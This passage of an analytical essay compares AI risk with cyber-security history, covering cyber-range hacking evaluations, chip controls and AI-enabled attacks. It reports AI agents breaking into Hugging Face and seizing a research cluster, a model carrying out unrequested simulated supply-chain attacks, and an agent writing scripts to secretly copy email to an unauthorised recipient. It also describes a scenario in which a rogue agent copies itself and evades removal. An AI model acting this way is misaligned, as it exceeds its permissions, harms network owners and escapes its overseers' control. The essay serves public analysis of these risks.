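States built Stuxnet and EternalBlue, but companies build frontier AI models. In *High vs. Low AGI*, the independent researcher Max (2025) argues that customers, regulators and public opinion constrain commercial systems, while state-built systems operate in secret under a chain of command. If so, company ownership should make cyber policy's secrecy and focus on offence less likely to recur with AI.

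OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's model Astra used two zero-days during a test, and that OpenAI was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. The NSA, by contrast, kept EternalBlue to itself for more than five years. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave early access to its model Mythos to some large technology and financial companies and to 40 organisations that look after critical software. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws before others had similar tools. This helped defenders, but a private company chose which ones to help.

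Companies have also published more about their failures than intelligence agencies usually do. OpenAI released a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the warning signs in May and June, and most of the following week, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

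The companies have commercial reasons both to warn and to keep quiet, since a frightening claim advertises a powerful product and admitting failure can lead to a lawsuit. In the spring the technology journalist Tom Quinn wrote that it was still unclear whether the "much-hyped" Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. This was fair, because government testers could not yet tell whether it could attack a well-defended network. But by December two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder simulated network.

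Security companies profited from fear of hackers for decades, so self-interested warnings are not new with AI. Company ownership of AI weakens the prediction that secrecy will follow, but it is not evidence for or against the danger being real.

### Testing before anyone is hurt

Researchers can test an AI model before its release and give the next model the same test, whereas Leon Panetta's audience in 2012 had no way to check how close an attacker was to paralysing the country. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's hardest tests use simulated networks called cyber ranges.

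One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates this would take human experts about 20 hours. The newer range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger protections, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. A model starts without login credentials and has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

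| 2026 test | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | |
| The Last Ones, May | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

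The May result comes from The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The improvement from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten could easily be luck. The December result could not easily be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. The real rate under these conditions is probably higher. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

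But a simulated range is easier to attack than a real network in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding.
- An important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
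- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company.

A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models more access than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute as saying the models started from "a position of assumed compromise". Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought many real networks might be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

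Tests on real software and hardware show a less dramatic improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-evaluation company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 per cent of the company's hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

Tests on a cyber range cannot show whether anyone would launch such an attack, how long a hospital would be without its records, or whether the damage would spread to other organisations. Cyber security also had convincing tests, such as one in 2007 in which engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it computer commands. The test showed that code could destroy physical equipment, but the predicted catastrophe did not follow. Measurement makes it much harder to dismiss claims about AI's abilities as exaggeration, but people can still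 repeat the mistake made in cyber security of assuming that someone will use those abilities.

For loss of control, researchers can also partly measure use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would attack targets without being told to. The targets were all simulated, and AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour. GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

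Researchers can run an AI model through the same crisis repeatedly, which intelligence agencies have never been able to do with a foreign government. The model might still behave differently in the real world, especially if it recognises a test. Testing can also cause harm, since the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies in Anthropic's reports all happened during evaluations.

### Recovery and repair

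After NotPetya, Maersk rebuilt its systems in about ten days. Hugging Face's security team dealt with the effects of the July attack in two weeks, according to the California complaint. So far the AI incidents have been about as recoverable as ordinary hacking, although no one can undo the exposure of personal data.

Dario Amodei has predicted an event much worse than past cyber incidents, in which a swarm of agents takes over the internet. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and described the result as a "persistent botnet". The 24 widespread cyber incidents on Tom Johansmeyer's list cost roughly that much combined. The world economy could recover from such a loss if defenders could remove the botnet.

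In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) explain why defenders might not be able to remove an AI agent that is out of control. In their scenario, a government builds an agent that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself, then loses control of it. The agent copies itself to other networks, stores parts of its model on many computers and replaces whatever defenders delete. Since nobody can be sure of having found every part, the agent could come back after a clean-up that seemed to succeed.

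Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that there was no public evidence of anyone deploying such an agent, and that a model spread across distant computers would run slowly. They answer the objection that its traffic would reveal it by citing thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that went unnoticed. The comparison is weak because a thief needs to move the data only once, while a large AI model has to keep using powerful computers, whose owners may notice. Their scenario is a reason to plan for a long clean-up, but it does not establish that the clean-up would fail.

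Human extinction would be irreversible, so even a small chance of it is important. But its irreversibility is not evidence about how large that chance is.

A more immediate difference is that flaws in AI models have no settled repair. The maker of ordinary software can usually fix a flaw once someone finds it, but retraining a model is less predictable. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. Software patches can also break things, but engineers can normally find the faulty code and reverse the change.

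Cyber losses have stayed limited partly because defenders could restore systems and fix the cause. If they cannot do that with a misaligned AI system, past cyber losses are a poor guide to future losses from AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align AI far more capable than people. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That number is a personal judgment, but admitting that the company lacked a plan went against his employer's interest.

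### Chips as a point of control

An exploit is a small file that anyone can copy, as happened when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes many thousands of advanced chips. A handful of companies design and manufacture these chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Governments can count chips and inspect data centres, which they could never do with exploits, so the poor results of export controls on spyware are not a good reason to expect chip controls to fail.

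But a finished model is also a file, and using it takes far fewer chips than training it. Dubber and Lazar warn that someone with a leaked copy of a military agent's model could rebuild the agent. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download. In 2025 AISI found that these open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the more recent advances as quickly. Restricting chips can probably give defenders more time, but it cannot keep an ability scarce for long.

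Chips also give governments a power that cyber officials never had. A state that decides who may buy them can decide who may build frontier models, so warnings of catastrophe could lead to more state control than they did in cyber security. Max describes export controls as a way to impose strategic priorities on a commercial field. In this respect the cyber precedent is more relevant to AI, because American cyber policy shows how a security problem can strengthen already powerful institutions.

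State control can be civilian and public. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway announced a declaration calling for compulsory tests of AI models before release and a legal ban on selling those that fail. Regulators already treat medicines in much the same way.

### When people use AI to attack networks

AI-enabled cyberattacks are both a cyber risk and an AI risk. On 26 November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an attack and took some services offline as a precaution. Four days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, then said that the government was "confirming" it. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that other official statements that day were more cautious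 and that Burnham did not explain what the AI had done. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, since WannaCry reached some 150 countries within days without AI.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) continued to pay pensions and benefits after an AI-enabled cyber-attack. Its website for universal credit, a benefit for people who are unemployed or on low incomes, returned after six days, though other services were still down, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). As in Estonia in 2007, public websites failed while essential services continued.

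The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, it found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and did nothing that ordinary attackers could not do, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Most of the differences between AI and cyber therefore matter less here than they do for loss of control:

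| Difference | Effect on the precedent for loss of control | Effect on the precedent for AI-enabled cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Weakens it | None, because people still choose to attack |
| Company ownership | Weakens the prediction of secrecy only | Weakens the prediction of secrecy only |
| Measurement | Weakens the charge of exaggeration about ability and behaviour | Weakens the charge about ability only |
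| Recovery and repair | Weakens it | None, if defenders can restore systems as before |
| Control of chips | Strengthens the warning about state power | Strengthens the warning about state power |

AI reduces the expertise an attacker needs. If criminals have not caused a cyber catastrophe because they lacked expertise, the absence of one so far is less reassuring now that a model can break into a hardened test network for $168. China and Russia already had the expertise, so cheap AI gives them little new reason to stop holding back. The record of past attacks is still a fairly good guide to their behaviour in peacetime, but a worse guide to what criminals might do.

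Sabotaging a power station also takes much more than gaining control of a company's computers, and may require detailed knowledge of the equipment. The NCSC's own forecast is more modest than the cyber-doom scenarios. The agency considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast has a deadline and an investigator could check it, unlike Michael Hayden's prediction of an attack in "one year or five".
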